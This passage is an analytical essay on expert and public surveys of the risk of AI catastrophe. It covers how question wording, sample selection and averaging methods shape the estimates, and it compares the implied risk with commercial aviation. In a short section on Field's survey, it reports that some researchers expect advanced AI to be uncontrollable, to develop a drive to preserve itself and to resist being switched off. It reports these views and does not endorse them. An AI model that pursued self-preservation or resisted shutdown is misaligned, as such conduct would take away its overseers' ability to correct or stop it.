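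Grace doubts that this undermines her survey. A person who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. AI Impacts also knows of no other study that has found the effect. The lightning example may have pulled people's answers down, just as a scale from 0 to 100 may pull them up. It is hard to say which format gets closer to what respondents believe, or whether many of them have a settled belief.

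Forecasts can also mislead when the question is misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. But the question had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. They could all have answered 23% while being certain that most of the panel would choose another scenario. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error.

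Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that some of them required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines that outperform people at every task, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. His criticism is fair for the question about the effects of such machines, but the general question about extinction or disempowerment didn't require that assumption, and its median answer was still 5%.

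Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and the survey doesn't require them to support their predictions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it because its question about extinction didn't specify how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, since this treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. These criticisms are strong against treating 5% as a measurement of the risk. They matter less for Grace's more modest purpose of finding out whether AI researchers in general think the danger deserves attention.

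### Who chooses to answer

Self-selection may greatly affect the estimates. The Harvard audience polled by Kestin and Soares gave a mean of 50.5% before the talk, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in 2023. Some of the difference may come from the questions' wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

AI Impacts looked for a similar bias in its own sample. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate was still 5%. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the final page, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less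 likely to reply, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so the known biases don't all shift the results in the same direction.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. She ignored her own invitation, as she ignores most emails from strangers asking her to do work, and she suspects that junior researchers are more likely to reply.

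AI Impacts' checks make it unlikely that a worried minority produced the 5% median. They also give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. If people who can barely remember thinking about the question give the same median as everyone else, 5% is probably a first impression for many respondents rather than the result of analysis.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters are biased too, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk seriously. But the XPT's superforecasters put the probability of extinction through AI at only 0.38%, which shows little sign that worry about AI drew many of them to forecasting.

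### Why argument did not produce agreement

The middle half of the AI experts in the XPT put the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, a 48-fold range, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The XPT's report concluded, "Few minds were changed during the XPT, even among the most active participants". Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that almost no available evidence can change a forecaster's mind, so people leave with roughly the beliefs they brought. The Forecasting Research Institute's later study of people who disagreed about AI found that many of their disagreements came from broader differences in worldview.

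Agreement in a future tournament might not mean much either. The XPT's medians are now public, so participants rewarded for predicting each other's answers could start from those medians and make small changes. The range of forecasts would then narrow without anyone having learned more about AI.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of the beliefs behind such disagreements. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in Cambridge. The survey measured how far respondents agreed with nine statements, rather than asking them for probabilities, and their answers tended to fall into two patterns.

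People in the first camp see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People in the second camp see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The camps are tendencies rather than separate groups. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

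The second camp was more familiar with ideas from AI safety research. One of these is instrumental convergence, the theory that intelligent agents with very different aims will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

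Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it, but his data allow other explanations. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and the handful of safety researchers in the sample would by themselves strengthen the link between knowledge and worry. The link is also weak in places. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their views hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that information alone would win sceptics over. The more worried respondents also knew slightly less about everyday machine learning methods.

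### The record on AI progress

If policymakers must use such forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to the superforecasters than to the AI experts, because earlier research found that trained forecasters outperform specialists. But on the XPT's short-term questions about AI, the specialists did better. In 2022, participants forecast how AI systems would perform on three standard tests by mid-2025 and whether one would by then have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the answers in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems actually achieved, and the specialists 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. However, there were only four questions,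 and a single unexpectedly fast trend could explain all four misses.

AI researchers' longer-range forecasts have shifted in the same direction. Portfolio reports that their median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the late-2024 survey. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, although only eight years had passed. The question hasn't resolved, so the shift doesn't prove that the early answers were wrong, and AI Impacts broadened its sample between the surveys, which may explain part of the shift. But repeated changes in one direction suggest that researchers were slow to account for the trend.

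Underestimating what AI can do is not the same as underestimating the danger. A catastrophe forecast multiplies the chance that someone builds very powerful AI by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster puts the first at 50% by 2100 and the second at 2%, for a total of 1%. If powerful AI is certain, the total rises to 2%. To reach 12%, the forecaster would also have to raise the second number, which no benchmark result has tested. Faster progress could raise it by leaving less time for precautions, as LEAP's experts expected, but that is also a judgement that hasn't been scored.

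Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI milestones because researchers can check them, but milestones that matter are hard to find. For example, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the forecast but think we can learn little from it about AI's effects on the world.

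### Mean, median and geometric mean

Even if every expert answers honestly and carefully, the overall estimate depends on how their answers are combined. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. Their mean is 10.4% and their median is 2%. Their geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is 0.96%. The mean is almost eleven times the geometric mean.

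Very low answers affect the geometric mean much more than the mean or the median. If the lowest answer were 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the mean and the median would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.38%. A single answer of 0% would reduce it to zero. Researchers often take the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) instead of the probabilities. This gives 1.1% here, but an answer of 0% would reduce it to zero too. In the survey of 42 people, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* replaced answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%.

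A government estimating expected deaths should use the mean if it considers the five experts equally likely to be right. Each expert's figure then has a one-in-five chance of being the true risk, and the overall probability is the mean of the five. If the government has reason to distrust the expert who said 40%, it should give that answer less weight in the average. The median better describes what a typical expert thinks. It also shows whether most experts put the risk above a given limit. A median of 2%, for example, means that most of these five put the risk above 1%. The geometric mean is suitable when the experts are all estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Whether AI forecasts fit that description is debatable. In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, its author defended the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepted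 that there was a reasonable case for simple means.

The choice matters even more when a forecast has several steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the four equally likely combinations have risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. In three of the four, the risk is below 10%, and most of the 25% comes from the fourth.

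*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applies this reasoning to the six steps and arrives at a best estimate of 1.6%, whereas the average answers in the same survey multiply to 18.7%. The essay concludes that the true risk is more likely than not to be under 3%. Even if that is correct, the mean could still be the right input for expected deaths, because even a small chance of a very high risk adds to the expected toll. The essay recommends spending more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, because the average of the two gives little help in choosing a strategy.

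## How likely does the public think an AI catastrophe is, and how much risk will it accept?

In 2023, American adults put the chance of human extinction from AI higher than AI researchers did. That June, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the answers to match the US population, it estimated a median of 15% and a mean of 26%. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts that October gave a median of 5%, though their question also covered permanent disempowerment and had no deadline.

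However, the most common answer among the adults was about 1%, and Rethink Priorities estimated that 13% of Americans would answer exactly zero. A minority with very high answers pulled up the mean, as in the surveys of AI researchers.

### How the format changes the answer

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities had asked Americans about the same outcome using a scale of words instead of percentages. It estimated that 66% of the population would choose "not at all likely". People's worry about AI hardly changed between the two surveys, so a sudden change of mind probably doesn't explain the difference. If the two questions covered similar periods, at least 16% of Americans would have called extinction "not at all likely" in April and given it a chance of 15% or more in June, because the two groups made up 66% and 50% of the population.

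A 15% chance is slightly less than the chance of rolling a six with one die, and few people would call that "not at all likely". Many respondents probably had no probability in mind until the survey asked them for one. Rethink Priorities itself warns that people who answer in percentages may not fully understand what those percentages imply.

People can interpret a yes-or-no question about extinction risk in two ways. In October 2025, 1,413 adults answered a text-message survey by Roy Morgan, an Australian polling company, and 25% said that AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could say yes, because 1% is a risk, or no, because they don't expect extinction to happen. If everyone who gave a chance above zero had said yes, a public like the American one of 2023 would have produced about 87% yes answers. The countries and periods differ,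 but a gap this large suggests that many Australians said no while thinking extinction possible.

Roy Morgan's question is more useful for tracking change because the company also asked it in 2023. The share saying yes rose from 20% to 25% over the two years. It was highest among people aged 25 to 34, at 32%, and lowest among those over 65, at 21%. Among those aged 18 to 24 it was only 22%, so concern doesn't simply fall with age. Men and women gave almost the same answers.

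Naming AI as the cause may also raise people's estimates. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked two groups of Americans how likely humanity was to go extinct this century from any cause. The median was 5% in both groups. The risk from AI can't be larger than the risk from all causes, yet the median for AI alone in the Rethink Priorities poll was three times as high. Both teams recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Coleman's groups were small, with 185 and 251 people, and each study surveyed different people, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves. But AI researchers' answers about loss of control in 2023 also put the risk from one cause above the total that includes it.

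Survey answers also depend on whether people are asked when extinction will happen or how likely it is. Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. In their own surveys, about three-quarters of participants put the chance this century at 1% or higher. Both results could be correct, since a person can think extinction is 5% likely this century and still expect it much later. The public could therefore look unconcerned or alarmed, depending on which result a poll reported.

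The public's estimates also seem to change less with the size of the event than experts' do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public gave a 35% chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. That is only a little over twice the 15% chance that Americans gave of everyone dying by 2100. Experts gave a 62% chance of the smaller event but, even assuming rapid AI progress, a 5% chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 2050. The two public figures come from different surveys three years apart, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason to be careful with any claim that the public thinks extinction is more likely than experts do.

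### Jobs, attacks and unrest

Most of the newer polls ask about less extreme harms. For a study released in May 2026, King's College London surveyed 2,000 members of the British public, along with separate groups of students, young people and employers. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that 57% of the public thought AI would lead to widespread unemployment, and half thought its impact would be worse than a normal recession. Twenty-two percent of the public thought job losses from AI would be severe enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 34% of the 1,000 university students, according to The Tab's *KCL study finds a third of students think AI will remove jobs* (2026).

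In July 2025, the National Security College at the Australian National University asked people in Australia to rate the seriousness of 15 threats over the next decade. Startup Daily's *Around 3 in every four Australians see AI has a threat* (2025) lists the use of AI to attack Australian people and businesses among the five that most people rated as major or moderate. Traditional security concerns ranked lower. The question doesn't show whether people rated a threat as serious because they thought it likely or because they thought its effects would be severe.

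These polls suggest that many people expect AI to do serious harm within their lifetimes. They don't measure how many expect a catastrophe, because they cover harms such as mass unemployment, which need not kill anyone, and cyberattacks on businesses, which are far below any threshold used in the expert forecasts.

### What SARA measured

Fewer researchers have asked how much risk people would accept. The team behind SARA did so in Australia and compiled its technical report on 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Three of the results that Noetel published in January 2026 bear directly on risk tolerance:

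| What respondents considered | Result | What it implies about the acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| How safe AI systems should be, compared with commercial aviation | 94% expect them to be at least as safe | A 1-in-30-million risk of death, if using AI is like taking a flight |
| A 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | About half refuse | About 1 in 100 for a person in the middle of the group |
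| A 10-year delay in advanced AI that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% support it | No limit, only a preference for the safer of two options |

Noetel's article reports 933 respondents but doesn't include the exact wording of the questions or explain how the team recruited and weighted its sample. It also doesn't define "catastrophic" for these questions or state what period the 1%, 5% and 0.5% cover. If the 933 had been a random sample of Australians, the margin of error would be about three percentage points for a result near 50% and less than two for the 94%. Sampling error of that size would not change any of the three findings, but the wording of the questions could, given how much a change of format affects people's answers about likelihood.

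### The aviation standard

Commercial aviation causes about 150 deaths a year, or a 1 in 30 million risk of death per passenger per flight, by Noetel's figures. Few people are likely to know these numbers, and the article doesn't say whether respondents saw them. Respondents may have meant only that AI should be very safe. They may also have been thinking of how aviation is kept safe, through certified aircraft, trained pilots and public investigations after every crash. Someone can want similar rules for AI companies without having chosen a maximum probability of disaster.

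Even if respondents had seen the number, they would have had to decide what counts as a flight. If a flight is one conversation with a chatbot, and people have a billion conversations a day, a 1-in-30-million risk of death in each would kill about 33 people a day, or roughly 12,000 a year. This is 80 times the number who die in commercial aviation each year, so hardly anyone who asked for aviation-grade safety would be satisfied. If a flight is instead the release of a new AI model, with everyone in the world on board, each release would have a 1-in-30-million chance of killing everybody. If companies released one model a day, the total risk would reach one in a thousand after about 82 years, and the average wait for a fatal release would be about 82,000 years.

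If each conversation with an AI counts as a flight, people would die every day. If each AI release counts as a flight, there would probably be no deaths for thousands of years, until one release killed everyone. Someone could accept one of these outcomes and reject the other, even though both meet the same 1-in-30-million standard.

The aviation question also seems not to have required respondents to give up anything, or wait for anything, in return for the safety they asked for. Research on self-driving cars suggests that people hold machines to a high safety standard anyway. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) describes 2020 experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people accepted automated cars only if they were substantially safer than human drivers. It also cites a 2019 study by Nees, who found that most people rate their own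 driving as above average, so they would consider a car "as safe as the average driver" less safe than themselves. Even a familiar standard can therefore be unclear, because people may have the wrong idea of it.

### The trade

SARA offered something in return when it asked about the 1% risk, and the answers imply a much higher limit. About half of respondents refused, so up to half were willing to accept a 1% chance of catastrophe, which is 300,000 times the risk of death on a single flight. A lifetime of flying might be a fairer comparison. Someone who takes two flights a year for 75 years runs a total risk of about 1 in 200,000, and 1% is still 2,000 times that.

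If everyone answered both questions and either accepted or refused the trade, at least 44% of respondents must have expected aviation-grade safety and also accepted the 1% risk.

They weren't necessarily inconsistent, since an end to climate change and 20 more years of life are worth much more than a plane trip. Someone could reasonably want everyday AI products to be as safe as airliners but accept a larger risk, once, for an enormous benefit. But anyone who meant the aviation standard as an absolute limit on AI would violate it by accepting the trade. The published results don't show how people meant the standard.

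For someone who expects to live another 40 years, a 1% chance of dying now shortens expected life by about five months, while the offer adds almost 20 years. Anyone who believed the offer and cared only about their own lifespan should have accepted it. Some who refused may have been thinking of their children, or may have felt that nobody is entitled to gamble with everyone's life. Others may have doubted that AI could deliver the benefits, or may not want to live 20 years longer. Because the question combined two benefits, the answers don't show how much people valued either one.

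Noetel's comparison with expert forecasts uses the aviation answer. Using the same respondents' answers to the trade would give a far smaller gap. Researchers could narrow this uncertainty by offering each person the same benefit at several levels of risk, such as 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and recording the highest risk they accept. They could then repeat this with a smaller benefit to see how far the limit moves.

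### Waiting for a safer system

Eighty percent of respondents said they would support waiting ten years for advanced AI if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Noetel adds that a majority supported even a 50-year delay, although many respondents would not live to see the end of it.

Most respondents would rather delay advanced AI by ten years than run an additional 4.5 percentage points of risk. Those who support the delay may still consider a 0.5% risk intolerable, since they would choose it over 5% either way. They also may not believe that the current risk is 5%, because the question supplied that number.

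How much people give up by waiting depends on what they expect from AI. Someone who expects it to cure cancer gives up far more than someone who mainly expects better chatbots. Support for a delay could therefore come from a strong dislike of risk or from low hopes for the technology, and a government would want to know which. Respondents also had to assume that waiting would make AI ten times safer. Opponents of a pause often dispute this, and someone who shares their doubts could support the delay in the survey but oppose a real one.

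People may well be more willing to accept a delay when a survey guarantees what they would gain from it. *Người dân Australia gia tăng lo ngại về AI*, a report by the Vietnamese national broadcaster VOV, cites a recent Resolve Political Monitor poll in which 31% of Australians favoured slowing AI development and 10% favoured pausing it. The combined 41% is about half the support for SARA's ten-year delay. However, the two polls differ in date and wording, and VOV's account is second-hand.

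### When extinction would become the highest priority

At first sight, five studies by Coleman and colleagues suggest that people tolerate a great deal of risk. The studies had 2,147 participants, 143 in China and the rest in the United States. The researchers asked how likely human extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the first American study and 40% in China. In the American group, 71% set this threshold above their own estimate of the risk, as did 64% of the Chinese group.

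The question measured priority rather than tolerance, so the answers don't mean that people would accept a 30% chance of extinction. A citizen could want the government to forbid any AI system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and still think hospitals should get more government money and attention. A ban may require little of either, whereas making AI risk the highest priority puts it ahead of everything else.

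The question also covered extinction from every cause, including natural ones, and participants were offered no benefit for bearing the risk. This is very different from a company asking permission to create a new danger.

Other answers in the study support the reading that people are not content with the current risk. About two-thirds of participants said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, and most of the others considered it neither good nor bad. In the first American group, 92% said humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. The group's median answer was that the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk, more than five times the 2% they believed it was spending.

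How much priority people give to preventing extinction depends heavily on whether they consider it alone or rank it against other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63% of the first American group agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". When a second group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* also reports that 183 Americans who considered extinction on its own rated work to prevent it, on average, as more important to fund than other areas of government, such as education and health care.

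The first American group's answers are inconsistent. If everyone answered all the questions, at least 34% said both that preventing extinction should be the very highest priority and that extinction wasn't likely enough to justify that. It is easy to agree with a strongly worded statement about saving humanity, and doing so may express little more than approval.

The 30% isn't stable either. In a later study with 1,000 Americans, the median required likelihood was 20%. Half of the participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. Their median for human extinction was 9.5%, presumably because thinking about a million deaths helped them see more clearly how much worse the loss of all humanity would be.

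But their priorities hardly changed. Participants divided limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five other issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the other issue) to +3 (strongly favouring preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. In another experiment, with 568 people, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which multiplies an outcome's probability by its size, did not change priorities either. People apparently don't set their priorities by comparing a probability with a threshold, so the 30% can't serve as a threshold for policy.

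People can support action against a danger without thinking about it much, as most do with plane crashes. In a June 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, an estimated 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet 68% said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

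### Conditions on development

In polls about regulation, people say what they would require of AI companies before letting them continue. These polls are closer to the decisions governments face, though few mention a level of risk. In SARA, nine in ten respondents said their trust would increase with safeguards such as mandatory safety tests for the most advanced systems, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 83% thought regulation already lagged behind the technology. These answers show which safeguards people like, but not whether they would consider AI safe enough with them in place.

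When forced to choose, 74% of SARA respondents were more worried that the government would regulate too little, and 26% that it would regulate too much. Forced choices like this don't show how many people would prefer something in between. In Minderoo Foundation's Australian survey (*Safe AI Campaign Research Report*, 2026), the most popular option was a balanced approach that keeps people safe and allows innovation. When the same survey offered only minimal or strict rules, 69% chose strict rules.

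The foundation paid for the survey as part of a campaign for safer AI, and *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) presented the results on its behalf as a call for clear rules. The foundation's interest in the outcome doesn't make the figures false, and it also published the preference for balance, which supports its case less well. The survey ran from 20 to 28 January 2026. Only 9% of respondents had heard of the Australian government's planned AI Safety Institute, so most people's views on regulation can't have come from following the details of policy.

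In the British study by King's College London, two-thirds of the public said that the government should regulate AI companies closely even if this slowed development. Resolve's Australian poll found 81% in favour of rules to control the development of AI, according to VOV, but VOV mentions no such trade-off. The British result is therefore better evidence of what people would give up, although respondents could not tell whether "slows development" meant a delay of a month or a decade.

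### Using AI while distrusting it

People who want strict rules often use AI themselves. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that half of Australians use AI regularly. It also found that 65% expect a range of benefits from AI, such as less time on dull tasks, although trust and acceptance are low. Most of Roy Morgan's respondents said AI creates more problems than it solves for them personally. Someone could give both answers if they expect AI to bring some benefits but more problems.

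Using AI doesn't imply consent to a catastrophic risk, so the number of people who use it doesn't measure how much of that risk they would accept. A student who asks a chatbot to summarise an article saves a few minutes and adds almost nothing to the danger, and refusing to use it wouldn't make her any safer from an AI catastrophe. By contrast, someone who thinks an airliner is too dangerous can avoid the risk by not flying.

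People who use AI tend to view it more favourably. In the Resolve poll, 23% of people who use AI said it endangers humanity and society, compared with 60% of those who don't. Among regular users, 54% thought AI brings outstanding benefits along with some risks, compared with 26% of non-users. Experience may have reassured users, or people who were already afraid may have stayed away. A single poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

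Enthusiasm about AI can also go together with worry, as it does among British students. In the King's College London study, 77% of students used AI at least a few times a month, compared with 46% of workers. Students were more likely than the general public to call AI positive for humanity (43% to 24%), but also more likely to expect job losses severe enough to cause unrest.

### Outside Australia and the United States

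In a 2025 survey of 48 countries, an average of 42% of people said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, according to Macdonald, in *Government light touch regulation*. The British public is less positive: 39% disagreed that AI is good for humanity and 24% agreed. Among British women, 44% disagreed and 18% agreed. But respondents to these questions weigh good against harm at the level of risk they imagine, and people in two countries could answer differently because they expect different benefits.

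China is the only country besides the United States where Coleman and colleagues asked for probabilities. They expected lower estimates there because they thought people in more collectivist societies would worry less about technology and be more optimistic about the future. But the median Chinese estimate for extinction from any cause this century was 15%, three times the American median. With only 143 Chinese participants, the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the team recruited them through a different online service than the Americans. The result doesn't support the idea that the Chinese public is unconcerned about extinction, but it isn't specific to AI.

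Neither the Chinese study nor the British one, as reported, includes a question like SARA's trade, so we have little basis for saying whether people in other countries would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe as often as Australians did. ORI's *The End of the World*, which describes a project that began in May 2025, calls the existing scientific literature on public views of extinction "scanty". The project plans nationally representative surveys, experiments and focus groups on how people see these risks and what they would do about them.

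## How large is the gap, and how is it calculated?

Noetel puts the risk from AI at 4,000 or more times the risk from commercial aviation, or 30,000 times based on AI experts' forecasts. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked how likely an AI catastrophe was, not how it compared with flying, so both numbers depend on converting the answers into a quantity comparable with an aviation figure. Noetel's article doesn't show this calculation. One based on expected deaths closely reproduces both numbers, but Noetel may have used a different method.

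### Rebuilding the two multiples

Noetel cites forecasts of 2% to 12% by 2100, which match the XPT's medians for an AI catastrophe. The 2% came from the superforecasters and the 12% from the AI experts. Noetel attributes the whole range to people with proven records in forecasting tournaments, but that describes only the superforecasters.

For the superforecasters, the calculation would run as follows:

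1. A catastrophe kills at least 10% of 8 billion people, or 800 million. A 2.13% chance of that is 17 million expected deaths.
2. Extinction kills all 8 billion. A 0.38% chance of that is 30.4 million expected deaths.
3. The total is 47.4 million. Spread over the 75 years to 2100, it comes to about 632,000 a year.
4. Commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 632,000 is about 4,200 times that.

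The AI experts' medians of 12% and 3% give 336 million expected deaths, or 4.48 million a year. That is just under 30,000 times the aviation figure.

Noetel also asks readers to imagine five Dreamliners crashing every day. A toll 4,000 times that of aviation would be 600,000 deaths a year, or about 330 per crash, which is roughly a full load for the largest Dreamliner. This is further evidence that he was counting expected deaths.

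Other methods fit less well. Dividing each person's yearly risk by the 1-in-30-million risk of a flight gives about 2,400 and 17,000. Counting only extinction gives 2,700 and 21,000. Spreading the extinction deaths over 50 years instead of 75 gives 4,050 and 32,000, which also comes close, but the forecasts run to 2100 and there is no obvious reason to use 50 years.

### Changing the inputs

The reconstruction counts extinction twice, because an event that kills everyone also kills more than 10% of humanity. Subtracting the extinction forecast from the catastrophe forecast leaves a 1.75% chance of a catastrophe with survivors. The superforecasters' expected toll then falls to 592,000 a year, which is 3,900 times the aviation figure. The correction is small, but it puts the result just below "at least 4,000".

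A larger error probably has the opposite effect, making the gap look too small. The XPT's 10% threshold is the minimum death toll for a catastrophe, which could kill a third or half of humanity without causing extinction. If catastrophes short of extinction killed 30% of people on average, the superforecasters' multiple would rise to 6,400.

The aviation figure depends heavily on which years are counted. The "about 150" probably comes from EASA's *Air Operations*, a page by the European aviation regulator, which gives a five-year average of 144 deaths as of 2024. That average includes the pandemic, when far fewer people flew, and the yearly totals vary widely, from 72 deaths in 2023 to 244 in 2024. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, plus 35 among people not on board. One crash in Ahmedabad caused 241 of the deaths on board.

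Even for a single year, the count varies by source. In *The art, science and AI of reviewing global airline safety performance*, Learmount (2026) counts 420 deaths in 11 fatal accidents in 2025, whereas IATA counted eight fatal accidents. He also reports that 2,230 passengers and crew died in 1985. The superforecasters' multiple would be about 265 if measured against that year.

The table shows what each change does. Every row after the second starts from the version that counts extinction once.

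| Assumption | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original reconstruction | 4,200 | 30,000 |
| Extinction counted once | 3,900 | 28,000 |
| 72 aviation deaths a year, as in 2023 | 8,200 | 58,000 |
| 394 aviation deaths a year, as in 2025 | 1,500 | 11,000 |
| Catastrophes with survivors kill 30% of humanity | 6,400 | 41,000 |
| Extinction ten times less likely, same total chance of catastrophe | 1,800 | 10,000 |
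| Both probabilities a hundred times lower | 39 | 280 |

The size of the gap depends most on which forecasts are used. Using the AI experts' forecasts instead of the superforecasters' makes it seven times as large, and the experts differ even more among themselves. The middle half of the experts put the chance of extinction through AI between 0.25% and 12%. Counting extinction alone, that range gives a risk about 1,800 to 85,000 times what the public will accept.

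Extinction has a large effect on expected deaths because it kills so many more people than the smallest catastrophe. It makes up less than a fifth of the superforecasters' probability of catastrophe, but more than two-thirds of the expected deaths implied by their forecasts. For the experts, it makes up more than three-quarters of expected deaths.

The superforecasters' probabilities would have to be about 4,000 times too high for AI's expected toll to match aviation's. Changing the answer format in the XPT lowered one group's extinction estimates by much more than that, nearly a millionfold. If both of the superforecasters' probabilities fell that far, AI's expected toll would be less than one death a year, under 1/200 of aviation's. The size of the gap therefore depends on estimates that people may not hold very firmly.

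The Delphi study can't provide better figures, because an event can meet its threshold without killing anyone. Suppose its 21.5% for dangerous capabilities by 2030 referred only to events that killed exactly a million people. The expected toll would be 43,000 deaths a year, less than 300 times the aviation figure. A much higher probability would give a much smaller gap, and even that gap would be meaningless if many of the experts had in mind a $100 billion loss with no deaths. Saeri and colleagues make a simpler comparison, arguing that most risk-governance frameworks would not accept the probabilities of 10% or more that experts still gave several risks after pragmatic measures.

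### The risk now and the risk over a century

Noetel describes the five daily crashes as the level of risk that Australians "currently face", but they represent an average over 75 years.

The superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. If a catastrophe killed 800 million people, that would mean 80,000 expected deaths over eight years, or 10,000 a year. The multiple for this period is about 67. Even if the catastrophe meant extinction, the multiple would be about 670. The AI experts gave a 0.35% chance, which makes the multiple about 2,300 at 800 million deaths.

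More recent forecasts are higher. In mid-2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave a 0.08% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and a 1% chance if it progresses rapidly. If a catastrophe is again assumed to kill 800 million people, and the risk is spread over the four and a half years that remained, expected deaths per year are about 950 and 12,000 times the aviation toll. An estimate of how dangerous AI is today should use forecasts like these and state the pace of progress they assume.

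### Working backwards from 150 deaths

By the same calculation, the aviation standard would allow 150 expected deaths a year, or 11,250 by 2100. Dividing that total by 8 billion people gives a permissible chance of extinction of about 1 in 700,000 over the whole period, or 1 in 53 million a year. This assumes no deaths from smaller catastrophes. If the only danger were an event that killed a tenth of humanity, the permissible chance of it happening by 2100 would be about 1 in 70,000.

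The superforecasters' median for extinction is 1 in 263. Even Yann LeCun, one of the least worried well-known AI researchers, has said only that the chance of doom is below 1 in 10,000. If he meant extinction by 2100, his actual estimate would have to be at least 70 times lower than that bound to meet the standard.

Probably no one could demonstrate compliance with the aviation number. Airlines can count crashes over tens of millions of flights, but no record of past events would let a forecaster distinguish a 1-in-700,000 chance of extinction from a 1-in-7,000 chance. A government that applied the number literally would have to decide who carries the burden of proof, because developers would probably all fail to prove that they met it and critics would probably fail to prove a breach.

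### The risk to one person

Dividing the superforecasters' 632,000 expected deaths by 8 billion people gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 12,600 per person. The AI experts' forecast gives about 1 in 1,800. These figures describe the same forecasts as the multiples of 4,200 and 30,000, but they sound much less alarming.

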